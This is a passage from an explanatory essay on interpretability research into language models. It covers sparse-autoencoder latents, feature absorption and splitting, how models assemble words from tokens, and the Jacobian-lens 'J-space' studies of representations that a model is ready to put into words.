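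*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made the opposite change, keeping the trained language model and replacing parts of the autoencoder with random values that training couldn't freely alter. One such version rebuilt the model's activity as well as a fully trained ReLU autoencoder did, and did only 6 per cent worse than fully trained autoencoders of its own design. The dictionary has so many directions that a combination of a few can apparently fit most vectors, even when the dictionary is largely random.

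These results mean that researchers could still learn little about how a model works from a dictionary with good reconstructions and readable labels. Trained dictionaries may nonetheless contain real features. A latent that steers a model as its label predicts has passed a harder test than these scores.

### Concepts named in advance and concepts of the network's own

Most comparisons with probes begin with a concept that a person has named and illustrated with examples. This suits a linear probe well, since it can search every direction for the one that best separates the examples. A probe on latents has less information, because the dictionary never rebuilds the activity perfectly. Sparse autoencoders were meant to find concepts that nobody thought to look for, which probes can't do.

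The interpretability researcher Sam Marks made a related objection in a discussion of DeepMind's results. He argued that even if a dictionary split a model's activity perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few latents might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiments test whether classifiers work better when they rely on a small set of sensible concepts, not whether the dictionary is right. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap between the two probes would have been acceptable, but that a large one suggests the dictionary failed to find the right concepts.

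Another participant suggested that a model may have a concept close to harmful intent but slightly different from it. This person compared the researcher to a general whose foreign troops have their own idea of honour. To predict what the troops will do, the general has to understand that idea, even without sharing it. A fairer test of a latent would then be whether it predicts the model's behaviour, such as refusing a request, rather than whether it matches human labels.

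Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, show why the two kinds of search can give different answers. They treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a latent as the set of inputs that activate it. A search that starts with tigers might find three latents that are active for every tiger, while a search that starts with one of those latents might find that it is also active for cars. That latent has no single English label. It may mix two concepts or pick out one that English has no word for, depending on what tigers and cars have in common for the network.

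They also prove that some concepts need several latents. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so if temperatures lie along a line, no single latent can be active for lukewarm water alone. Two latents can identify lukewarm water by both being active, if one is active above 20 degrees and the other below 40. Someone who checked the latents one at a time would find "not cold" and "not hot", and might conclude that the network has no concept of lukewarm.

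Concepts that researchers discover in a network need different evidence from concepts they have already named. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the description of a latent as a hypothesis. A few texts that strongly activate the latent support it only weakly. The description should predict which new texts will activate the latent and which similar ones won't, and it should distinguish the latent from others with related meanings. To claim that the model uses the concept, a researcher also has to intervene on the latent and check whether the effect comes through the kind of unused route that Makelov and colleagues found.

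Sparse autoencoders currently have the best case as tools for discovery. Bhalla and colleagues cite their use in debugging commercial models and in finding possible biological markers of disease in a model trained on chemical modifications to DNA. Marks thinks they are also useful for removing a known concept when nobody has data that isolate it. He and his colleagues used one to correct a classifier that judged people's biographies partly by gender, switching off latents that looked related to gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, which Marks accepted as a sign that the task was easier than he had thought.

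Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary probe when the concept is known, and with a direction taken directly from the model's activity when the aim is to control its output. In one test they describe, the task was to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Difference-in-means scored 84.5 on the model's own activity and 42.3 on a sparse autoencoder's latents, but the two versions used different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues think a sparse autoencoder is more worthwhile when researchers have many questions about one model and can use the same autoencoder for all of them.

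Once researchers have found a latent, a person or a language model still has to describe it in words. Wu and colleagues found that the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope's latents tended to focus on particular text tokens and often missed more abstract concepts. A list of such descriptions can therefore make a model's concepts look closer to the size of words than they are.

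## Are the recovered features the size of words?

Researchers decide how many latents a dictionary has and how strongly training limits their activity. Both choices help determine whether a latent stands for mathematics, for algebra or for one word in an algebra textbook.

In 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic noticed that one latent in a small dictionary often corresponded to several narrower latents in a larger one. They called this feature splitting. One of their latents was active for text in base64, a code that writes computer data as strings of characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents with no common English names covered the same text. Within base64, one was active for letters, one for digits and one for strings that encode ordinary text.

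A small dictionary has to cover all kinds of text with few latents, so training favors latents that represent something common. With more latents, an autoencoder can reconstruct the activity more precisely by using separate latents for smaller differences. For example, one Gemma Scope dictionary has separate latents for text tokens that begin with a small "l" and with a capital "L". Either this division or a single latent for the letter could be useful. Because the divisions depend partly on the number of latents, we can't tell from one dictionary how finely a model divides things.

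### A latent for S that misses "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a more harmful kind of splitting. They studied whether latents track a word's first letter, because that letter is easy to check. They gave Gemma 2 a list of words, each followed by its first letter, and ended with a word whose letter the model had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activity at that last word, then found the latent that best matched each probe.

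In one dictionary, a latent was active for most tokens that begin with S. It was inactive for "short", although the model could spell the word and the probe classified it correctly. Instead, a second latent was active, which represented "short" in its various capitalisations. Its direction pointed slightly towards "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the first latent's did. But the second latent was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much information about the letter.

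Chanin and colleagues checked whether the model used this information by setting the "short" latent to zero. This reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent did. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, zeroing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The latent for the word was therefore providing some of the information that the latent for the letter would normally provide, which they call absorption.

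They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

Absorption can make a model's units look more like words than they are. Thousands of words begin with S, and the model may represent that property in the same way for all of them. But someone reading through the dictionary of latents would find one for "short" and take it for a simple word-sized concept. They would probably label the other latent "starts with S", since nearly all the examples that activate it would fit.

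### What a merged latent saves

Absorption results from the limit on activity. Suppose the directions for "piano" and "sonata" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the two concepts are always active together at strength 1. The activation vector is then always (1, 1). A dictionary with one latent for each concept needs both latents active at strength 1 to rebuild this vector, so the usual penalty, the sum of the activities, is 2.

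A merged latent for both has the direction (0.71, 0.71), because designers usually require each direction to have length 1. Without this requirement, the autoencoder could shrink the penalty indefinitely by lengthening the directions and reducing the activities. To rebuild (1, 1), the merged latent needs an activity of about 1.41. Both dictionaries rebuild the vector perfectly, but the merged latent has a lower penalty, so training favours it even if later parts of the network use "piano" and "sonata" separately. A Top-K autoencoder has no such penalty, but it can keep only a fixed number of latents active, so merging two allows another to be active.

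Concepts that always occur together are an extreme case. Suppose instead that pianos often appear without sonatas, but sonatas never appear without pianos. The penalties are then:

| Active concepts | Latents for "piano" and "sonata" | Latents for "piano" and "piano sonata" |
|---|---|---|
| Piano only | 1 | 1 |
| Piano and sonata | 2 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary has a lower sparsity penalty if its "piano" latent turns off whenever a sonata is present. The encoder can do this by giving the latent the weights 1 and −1, so that its score is 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for (1, 1). A researcher would then find a latent for pianos that misses piano sonatas, much as the latent for S misses "short".

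Chanin and colleagues proved a more general version of this result. They let merged directions be longer than 1, so the penalty in their version falls from 2 to 1. They also trained autoencoders on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding whenever the specific one was present.

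Even if pianos and sonatas can each occur alone, a dictionary with a spare latent can reduce its sparsity penalty by 0.59 on every piano sonata by adding a merged latent to the separate ones for "piano" and "sonata". Hofstadter thought that a pianist's symbols for "piano" and "sonata" might fuse through use. The dictionary can fuse them even when the network has not, so a latent for piano sonatas is poor evidence that the network treats the two as one thing.

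### Moving latents between dictionaries

Researchers would have a good answer to the question of size if dictionaries converged on one set of basic parts as they grew. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units has smaller parts).

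Eight dictionaries trained on the same layer of GPT-2 ranged from 768 latents to 98,304. The largest was 128 times the size of the smallest, but it used only about 44 latents at a time, compared with 35 for the smallest. It also reconstructed the layer's activity with less than half the error. A large dictionary therefore describes a text with about as many latents as a small one, but it can use more specific ones.

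Leask and colleagues tested what the extra latents add by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. Adding a latent makes the reconstruction of the activity more accurate if the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacks, and less accurate if it duplicates information already there, because that information is then added twice.

The researchers predicted whether adding a latent would improve the smaller dictionary or make it worse. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary usually improved it, so the researchers called them novel. The others usually made it worse unless the researchers also removed the similar latents already there.

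Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768. One of these was active for the phrase "make sure". When the phrase appeared, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger dictionary. This is evidence that the smaller dictionary did not simply represent the phrase through a broader latent, because it should then have rebuilt the phrase about as well as other text. Adding all the unmatched latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its overall error by almost 10 per cent. So small dictionaries are incomplete, and a missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

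Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in a smaller one. This is the reverse of splitting, and the larger dictionary seems to have combined what the smaller one kept apart. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes, much as Thorpe did for neurons. A limit on activity favours one latent for "blue square" over separate latents for "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary may therefore move from word-sized units to phrase-sized ones.

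### Taking Einstein apart

If a latent is a combination, it should be possible to recover the parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents, rather than on the activity of GPT-2 itself. It learned 2,304 parts and used about four of them for each latent. Language models described the parts, with some summarising by the researchers:

| Latent | Parts |
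|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Science and scientists; famous people; space and astronomy; Germany; electricity; words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities; words starting with R; Ireland; sports leagues |
| Android (the operating system) | Mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

A language model given only the descriptions of a latent's parts picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. The parts also resembled the latents of ordinary dictionaries of about the same size, and replacing the parts with those latents made the second autoencoder only slightly worse at rebuilding the directions. A single unit in a large dictionary can therefore look like a combination of units from a small one.

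Not all the parts are smaller than words. "Famous people" and "mobile phones" are broad concepts with ordinary English names, while the first letter of a word is a property of its spelling. The list for Einstein resembles a definition, but a poor one, because most of it apart from the capital E would also fit Max Planck. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation among the directions, so it left out much of what makes each latent distinctive.

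Another possible explanation for the parts is that the directions for Einstein and Planck overlap simply because the two men are similar, as the patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas do in Hinton and colleagues' example. An autoencoder could then extract "scientist" as a shared part even if the network always uses each man's direction as a whole. The experiment shows that the latents have common components, but not that the network builds Einstein's direction from them.

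Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. When they tried to classify texts with a single latent, the best dictionary size depended on the texts. They studied only two language models, and their dictionaries were smaller than the largest ones trained on commercial models. So they leave open whether canonical units exist and whether another method could find them.

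### The same data from a different start

The remaining requirement is uniqueness. An autoencoder begins with random weights, and if it recovers a network's real units, the starting weights shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their starting weights. They paired each latent in one dictionary with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and its direction both matched the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

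Two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents each, trained on the small research model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent of their latents. For the larger Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents each shared 30 per cent. When the researchers trained nine dictionaries on the small model, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared latents were meaningful. One was active for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted well when it would be active. Its closest partner in the other dictionary was unrelated, so a researcher who trained only that dictionary might conclude that the model had no such concept. Shared latents, such as those for percentage signs and adverbs like "often", were generally easier to describe.

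Leask and colleagues found much more agreement, with 94 per cent of the latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries having a close match in another dictionary of the same size. They used smaller dictionaries and ReLU autoencoders with the usual penalty, while Paulo and Belrose's main results come from Top-K autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement in smaller dictionaries and with the usual penalty, so the two results are compatible.

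Dictionaries can agree closely without having found the network's own units. If the penalty favours "piano sonata" over its parts, it may do so in every run, and all the dictionaries will agree on the merged latent. Low agreement doesn't show that the network has no units, because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, if a concept such as temperature lies along a curve, different dictionaries can divide the curve in different places and describe it equally well.

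### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Some newer designs are meant to keep both broad and narrow latents. Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, are trained with several dictionaries nested inside one another. In one version with 6,144 latents, the first 96 are trained to rebuild the activity as well as possible by themselves, as are the first 288, and so on up to the full set. If "starts with S" is among the first 96 latents and "short" is not, then when those 96 are used alone, the "short" latent can't make up for "starts with S" failing to fire on that word. This should reduce absorption.

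Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues compared this design with a standard Top-K autoencoder and four others in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026). They used the activity of three networks, including CLIP, as the networks processed images. For most designs, they treated one latent as the parent of another if it was active at least about 90 per cent of the time that the other was. In a good hierarchy, "tennis" would be the parent of "tennis racket", and both latents would be active for a picture of a racket.

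Even the standard autoencoder gave a sensible hierarchy for CLIP, but the hierarchy included only about a third of the latents and mostly had only two levels. Nesting by dictionary size reduced absorption, but the resulting latents were mostly broad, and parents were no more reliably general than their children. A different Matryoshka design, which nests the number of latents that may be active at once, did better. It trains the autoencoder to rebuild the activity with 64 latents, then 128, and so on. More than half of its latents belonged to the hierarchy, over 1,100 of them at the third level or deeper. Another design imposed a hierarchy of 361 groups from the start, but its children were often more general than their parents or had no clear meaning.

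None of these designs removed absorption completely. General latents went silent less often in the Matryoshka autoencoders, but a milder problem remained, which Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. When a general latent and a specific one were both active, the general one tended to be weaker when the specific one was stronger. Chanin and colleagues had seen something similar in artificial data, where the general feature's latent sometimes fell to about 0.2 instead of zero when they let the feature's strength vary. A latent for tennis might therefore be active for every picture of a racket, but too weakly to reflect how much the picture has to do with tennis.

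The hierarchies also contained some odd groups. One had chickens and angels under birds, with roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. Another had a general latent for "pool", with swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards below it. These don't look alike, but English uses "pool" for all of them, and CLIP learned from captions. Here a word does seem to have shaped one of the network's units, as Hofstadter later thought words shape people's concepts. The study doesn't cover text, and the hierarchies depend partly on how the researchers linked the latents.

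### One right division or many?

One explanation is that features have no single right size. Paulo and Belrose take roughly this view. They think researchers should look for useful ways to divide a network's activity into categories, which they can then divide further. A broad latent for science might be best for predicting the topic of a text, while a narrow one for Einstein might be best for explaining how the model answers a question about him.

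The way researchers draw circuits fits this view. In 2025 a team at Anthropic published diagrams of how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced some of its answers, using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. The team grouped latents with related meanings by hand, because individual latents were often too narrow to make a readable explanation. But researchers choose the groups and their labels, so word-sized labels may reflect what people find easy to read more than how the model works.

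The other explanation is that there is a right division and the tool often misses it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend a version of this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of a few atomic features, and that these features occur in many combinations with varying strengths. They prove that no other dictionary can describe the vectors exactly with fewer features at a time. A dictionary with fewer entries in total must sometimes use at least twice as many at once.

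They explain the idea with the example of a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is convenient until the person has to describe a tree by itself, which takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk". Separate words for trees and sidewalks would have been better.

This argument depends on how a dictionary limits activity. Suppose "piano" is active at strength 1 and "sonata" at 0.5, so the vector is (1, 0.5). A merged latent always contributes equal amounts of both, so the "piano" latent must supply the remaining 0.5. That makes two active latents, the same number as with a separate latent for each concept. If the dictionary limits the number of active latents, merging has no advantage here. But the usual penalty adds up their activities, which gives 0.71 + 0.5 = 1.21 for the merged version and 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the separate one. The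 usual penalty can therefore favour compounds even if the network is built from atoms.

The theory predicts that larger dictionaries recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, using two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the latents in dictionaries of about 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes. If larger dictionaries mostly replaced broad latents with narrow ones, far fewer should have had matches. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text also shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their latents. With principal component analysis, an older method, there was usually no overlap, and never more than 15 per cent.

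These results are good evidence for a stable core of latents but weaker evidence for a complete set of atoms, since 30 per cent of the latents lacked a match in at least one larger dictionary. Even a complete set could contain atoms of different sizes, because the theory allows both a general concept and a more specific one to be atoms. "Starts with S", "piano" and "make sure" could all be on the list. Peng and colleagues compare their atoms to the concepts that nearly every language has a word for, such as "river", "red" and "to drink". The comparison is suggestive, but the proof does not require an atom to be the size of a word.

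The two explanations make different predictions about general latents damaged by absorption. If the network has a fixed set of atoms, a large enough dictionary with a suitable limit on activity should recover "starts with S" whole, along with the latents for particular words. If there is no right division, the general latent need not recover, and it may gain more exceptions as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues found some general concepts that got worse at intermediate sizes and then improved, which supports the first prediction. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in dictionaries of 65,000 latents than in dictionaries of 16,000, which seems to support the second. But the two teams studied different models, and the right limit on activity may change with dictionary size. A fairer test would follow the same concepts in one model while varying both dictionary size and the limit.

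Researchers would also have to test what the network does with the parts. They could take a text about a piano sonata and remove only the "piano" direction from the model's activity. If the model then writes about a sonata for another instrument, and removing "sonata" instead leaves it writing about pianos, it can use the two concepts separately. If removing both together has an effect that the separate removals don't predict, such as stopping the model from mentioning Beethoven, then the network also uses "piano sonata" as a unit. Both results could hold in the same network, with some later layers responding to the parts and others to the whole.

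## Do language models build units the size of words, phrases or sentences?

A language model's tokenizer can split a word into several tokens, so the model doesn't receive the word as a unit. Meta's Llama 2, for example, receives "northeastern" as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. If the model has a unit for the whole word, its layers must have built it from these tokens. They would also have to build any unit for a name, an idiom or a sentence.

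### Putting words back together

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model's activity distinguishes real words from strings that only look like words. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. They recorded the activation vector at each item's last token in the 32-layer version of Llama 2, then classified each new item as a word or nonword using the four labelled items with the closest vectors. In the first layers this worked little better than guessing, but at layer 13 it was right 89 per cent of the time. With vectors from the second-to-last token, accuracy reached only 61 per cent, so the model seems to respond to a completed word and not just to pieces that often occur together.

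To find out whether the vector also identifies the word, the researchers split words that normally have a single token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". They compared the vector at the last token with the model's input vectors for every token in its vocabulary. Around layer 15, the closest input vector was that of the original word more than 80 per cent of the time. Words that always take several tokens have no input vector of their own, so for these the researchers copied the vector at the last token into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat a word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the right word in 64 per cent of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. The researchers could not recover about 23 per cent of these words from any layer.

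Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the words it assembles. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information between positions, and a feedforward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The researchers split country names in two and asked the model for the capitals, which it got right 88 per cent of the time. They then removed the feedforward outputs that resembled the whole name, which occurred in only about 5 per cent of layers. The score fell to 41 per cent, compared with 74 per cent when they removed the same number of outputs at random. This is good evidence that the later steps depend on a unit for the whole name.

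The assembled vectors can also serve as new vocabulary entries. After a short training run that adjusted only these entries, Llama 2 could process and generate many longer words as single tokens. It needed 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens for the same text and predicted Wikipedia text almost as accurately as before.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced this process in more detail using pairs of words split into tokens. Llama 2 can assemble "poor" from "po" and "or", but does badly with "error" from "err" and "or". Both words end in the same token, so any difference at that position must have come through attention. For thousands of such pairs, the researchers copied the second layer's attention output from the successful word to the failed one, which moved the activity near the end of the network 53 per cent of the way towards that of the successful word. With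 pairs that share their first token, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output had almost no effect, but copying the feedforward output again moved the activity 53 per cent of the way. Attention therefore brings in information about the first token, and the feedforward network combines it with the second.

The same division of labour appeared in all twelve models they tested, although some needed up to ten layers to do most of the assembly. Assembly can also fail when a model treats the end of one word as the start of another. When the researchers split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", Llama 2 predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun "draft" or "diet".

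Kaplan and colleagues think the feedforward networks retrieve words from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter reject a discrete lookup, because the result changed smoothly when they turned the feedforward output up or down. This test seems weaker than they suggest, since turning down a looked-up vector would also change the result gradually. The two accounts may be similar, because Kaplan and colleagues describe the lexicon as "soft", with several stored vectors contributing to one word.

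The lexicon may also contain pieces of words. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) found in *Defragmenting Language Models* that models tend to assemble the beginning of a word before the whole word. These pieces are steps towards a word and need not mean anything by themselves.

Busigin and Pinter's method works only for words that have a token of their own, because it compares the split word with its single-token form. Models constantly have to assemble rare words and technical terms, and might do so through a different process. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports further causal evidence from interventions on assembled words, but it also uses text split in ways the tokenizer normally wouldn't split it.

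### Names and idioms

Someone who knows the words "break" and "leg" can't work out from them that "break a leg" is a way of wishing an actor luck. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, suggest that a model must store such phrases as single items, the way it stores words made of tokens that mean nothing separately. They looked for signs of this in Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, respectively.

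Researchers trained linear probes to identify the token at a position, and the tokens near it, from the activation vector at that position. At most positions the probes could still do this after several layers. But at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", their accuracy fell in the early layers, both for "Star" and for "Wars" itself. The researchers call this erasure. They found the same effect at the end of words made of several tokens, but not at the earlier tokens of names.

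Feucht and colleagues used erasure to guess where the model's units begin and end. They gave each sequence of tokens a score based on how much the probes' confidence in the right tokens fell between layers 1 and 9. A drop for a token inside the sequence raises the score, and a drop for a token outside it lowers the score. For example, Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary". If the probes' confidence in "Cal" falls at the vector for "g", the score rises for "Calgary" and falls for "gary". The researchers then divided whole documents into the sequences with the highest scores.

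From 500 Wikipedia articles, this method produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2. About 45 per cent were names or words of several tokens, but the method found fewer than 2 per cent of all such words in the articles. In another collection of texts, the ten highest-scoring sequences included "lower case", "storm" and a row of 72 equals signs. For Llama 3, only 5 per cent of the sequences from Wikipedia were names or words of several tokens. Many of the others were longer, such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding".

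Llama 3's tokenizer has four times as many tokens as Llama 2's, so the model has to assemble fewer words from several tokens. Feucht and colleagues think this is why its units seem larger. If so, the size of the units a model builds depends partly on a choice engineers made before training. But the low recall makes the two models hard to compare, and nobody has a list of either model's real units to check the results against.

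Erasure also shows only that a linear probe can no longer find the separate tokens, not that the model has replaced them with one item or uses such an item later. The evidence is better for names, because Meng and colleagues had earlier found that a model's information about the Space Needle is concentrated at the last token of its name. For idioms and stock phrases, the evidence in this study comes entirely from reading the model's activity.

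Even if a model holds a phrase as one item, it still has to write the phrase token by token. Feucht and colleagues mention neurons in late layers that seem to do this, for example by promoting "rag" after "st" to produce "straggler". The slips of the tongue that Hofstadter discussed suggest that people do something similar.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Models can also represent a word well before they write it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latent, it wrote a different line ending in "habit".

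The model planned a word, although the plan affected a whole line. The experiment doesn't show that it represented the line as a whole, because the model could have chosen the last word first and worked out the rest as it wrote.

The same team asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same latents were active in all three languages, along with others specific to the language of the question. This suggests that part of the model represents smallness and oppositeness independently of the words of any one language. But a concept shared by "small" and "petit" is still about the size of a word. The latents also came from a learned dictionary, and the dictionary's size affects how finely it divides the model's activity, so they are not independent evidence of the size of the model's units.

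### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 another Anthropic team published a method that needs no learned dictionary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the representations that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the activation vector at one position in that layer, and h_final is the vector in the last layer, at that position or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first vector would change the second. The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts. Their method, the Jacobian lens, multiplies an activation vector by J_ℓ and then applies the model's usual output step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. It also gives each token a direction in each layer. Activity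 along that direction makes the model more likely to output the token, now or later.

One pattern can have different effects in different texts. A pattern for spiders might make the model produce "eight" after a question about legs and "web" in a story. Averaging over many texts reduces these local effects and leaves the general one, which is to make the model more likely to produce the word "spider".

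The lens often lists words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens lists "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the activity along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, the swap made the expected new answer rank first 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

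Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then uses it to find the number of legs. This is evidence against another explanation, that the swap worked because the "ant" direction already contained some of the answer "6".

A model can also use the same direction to answer different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised this to 101. The swap worked least well for numbers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in some other form.

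The method also produced an example of a planned rhyme. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens listed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme. In another test, the model answered in Chinese that the opposite of small is big. Swapping the English "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to "long".

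### Most of the activity lies elsewhere

Gurnee and colleagues call the verbalizable part of the activity the J-space. It consists of the vectors made by adding up a small number of token directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. In the layers where it matters, from just over a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end, the J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in activity. Most sparse-autoencoder latents point outside it, and many of those represent grammar and other bookkeeping.

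To find out whether this small part has distinctive effects, the researchers measured the patterns for various concepts without using the lens. They then split each pattern into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and repeated the swaps with each part. In one test, the model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it had to answer two-step questions.

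| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest words | New answer first on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the pattern inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part of the pattern outside it | 5% | 28% |

The part of the pattern inside the J-space accounted for only about 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variation in the first test and 10 to 15 per cent in the second. When the researchers kept the J-space from changing, the success rate for the part outside it fell from 28 to 6 per cent on two-step questions. So most of the outside part's effect also passed through the J-space.

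Other abilities depend on the J-space much less. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space, the model called a Spanish passage French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The researchers also removed the ten most active token directions at each position, sparing the words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this treatment left the model barely able to answer two-step questions, but it could still judge grammar, classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

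Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" of one theory of consciousness, in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has experiences.

### One word or many for one concept?

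The lens can't show that the units in the J-space are the size of words, because it has one direction for each text token. "Prompt injection", a type of attack on language models, appears as the separate entries "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. Gurnee and colleagues describe ways to extend the lens to longer expressions, but think these methods could be improved.

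Several words in the lens's output may also stand for one concept. When the model had read only "shark" at the start of a list, the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". With lists of 80 related words, nearly all of them appeared after the model had read the first few. With unrelated words, only about six of those already read appeared at a time. When the words are related, the model probably represents their category, which the lens shows as the names of its members.

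Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) think the estimate that about 25 token directions are active at once is inflated, because several tokens may describe one object or scene. They suggest that the J-space may hold something more like a single state of mind than dozens of separate contents. Their commentary appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the theory that Gurnee and colleagues drew on.

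They also found a possible link with symbols. At any moment, the lens gives a few tokens very high scores and most tokens low ones. They would expect this pattern from a continuous system that imitates discrete symbols, and they think the human brain may be one. But they point out important differences between the model and the brain. Their theory predicts specialised neurons for the workspace, whereas the J-space shares its units with the rest of the model's activity. The brain's workspace also depends on circulating activity, which a language model almost entirely lacks while it processes a single token.

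Dehaene and Naccache first objected that nobody had shown sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the J-space, which their theory requires. Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model mixtures of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, while later layers represented only one of the two countries. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a step towards what they had asked for, but still consider it unclear whether the J-space has limits like those of human attention.

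For the same collection, Neel Nanda, who leads a team studying language models at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. That makes it less likely that they depend on a peculiarity of Claude, but the replication doesn't remove the built-in bias toward single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of this problem. In some layers, the latents most closely aligned with the J-space had stronger effects on the next layer than the token directions did. They take this as a sign that the model's own units only roughly match single tokens.

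### Predicting a sentence at a time

Engineers can give a model larger units from the start instead of leaving it to build them. In December 2024, researchers at Meta introduced Large Concept Models, in which a "concept" is roughly a sentence. An existing encoder called SONAR turns each sentence into a vector. The model predicts the vector of the next sentence, and a decoder turns it back into text. Because SONAR gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors across about 200 languages, the model can produce text in languages it was not itself trained on.

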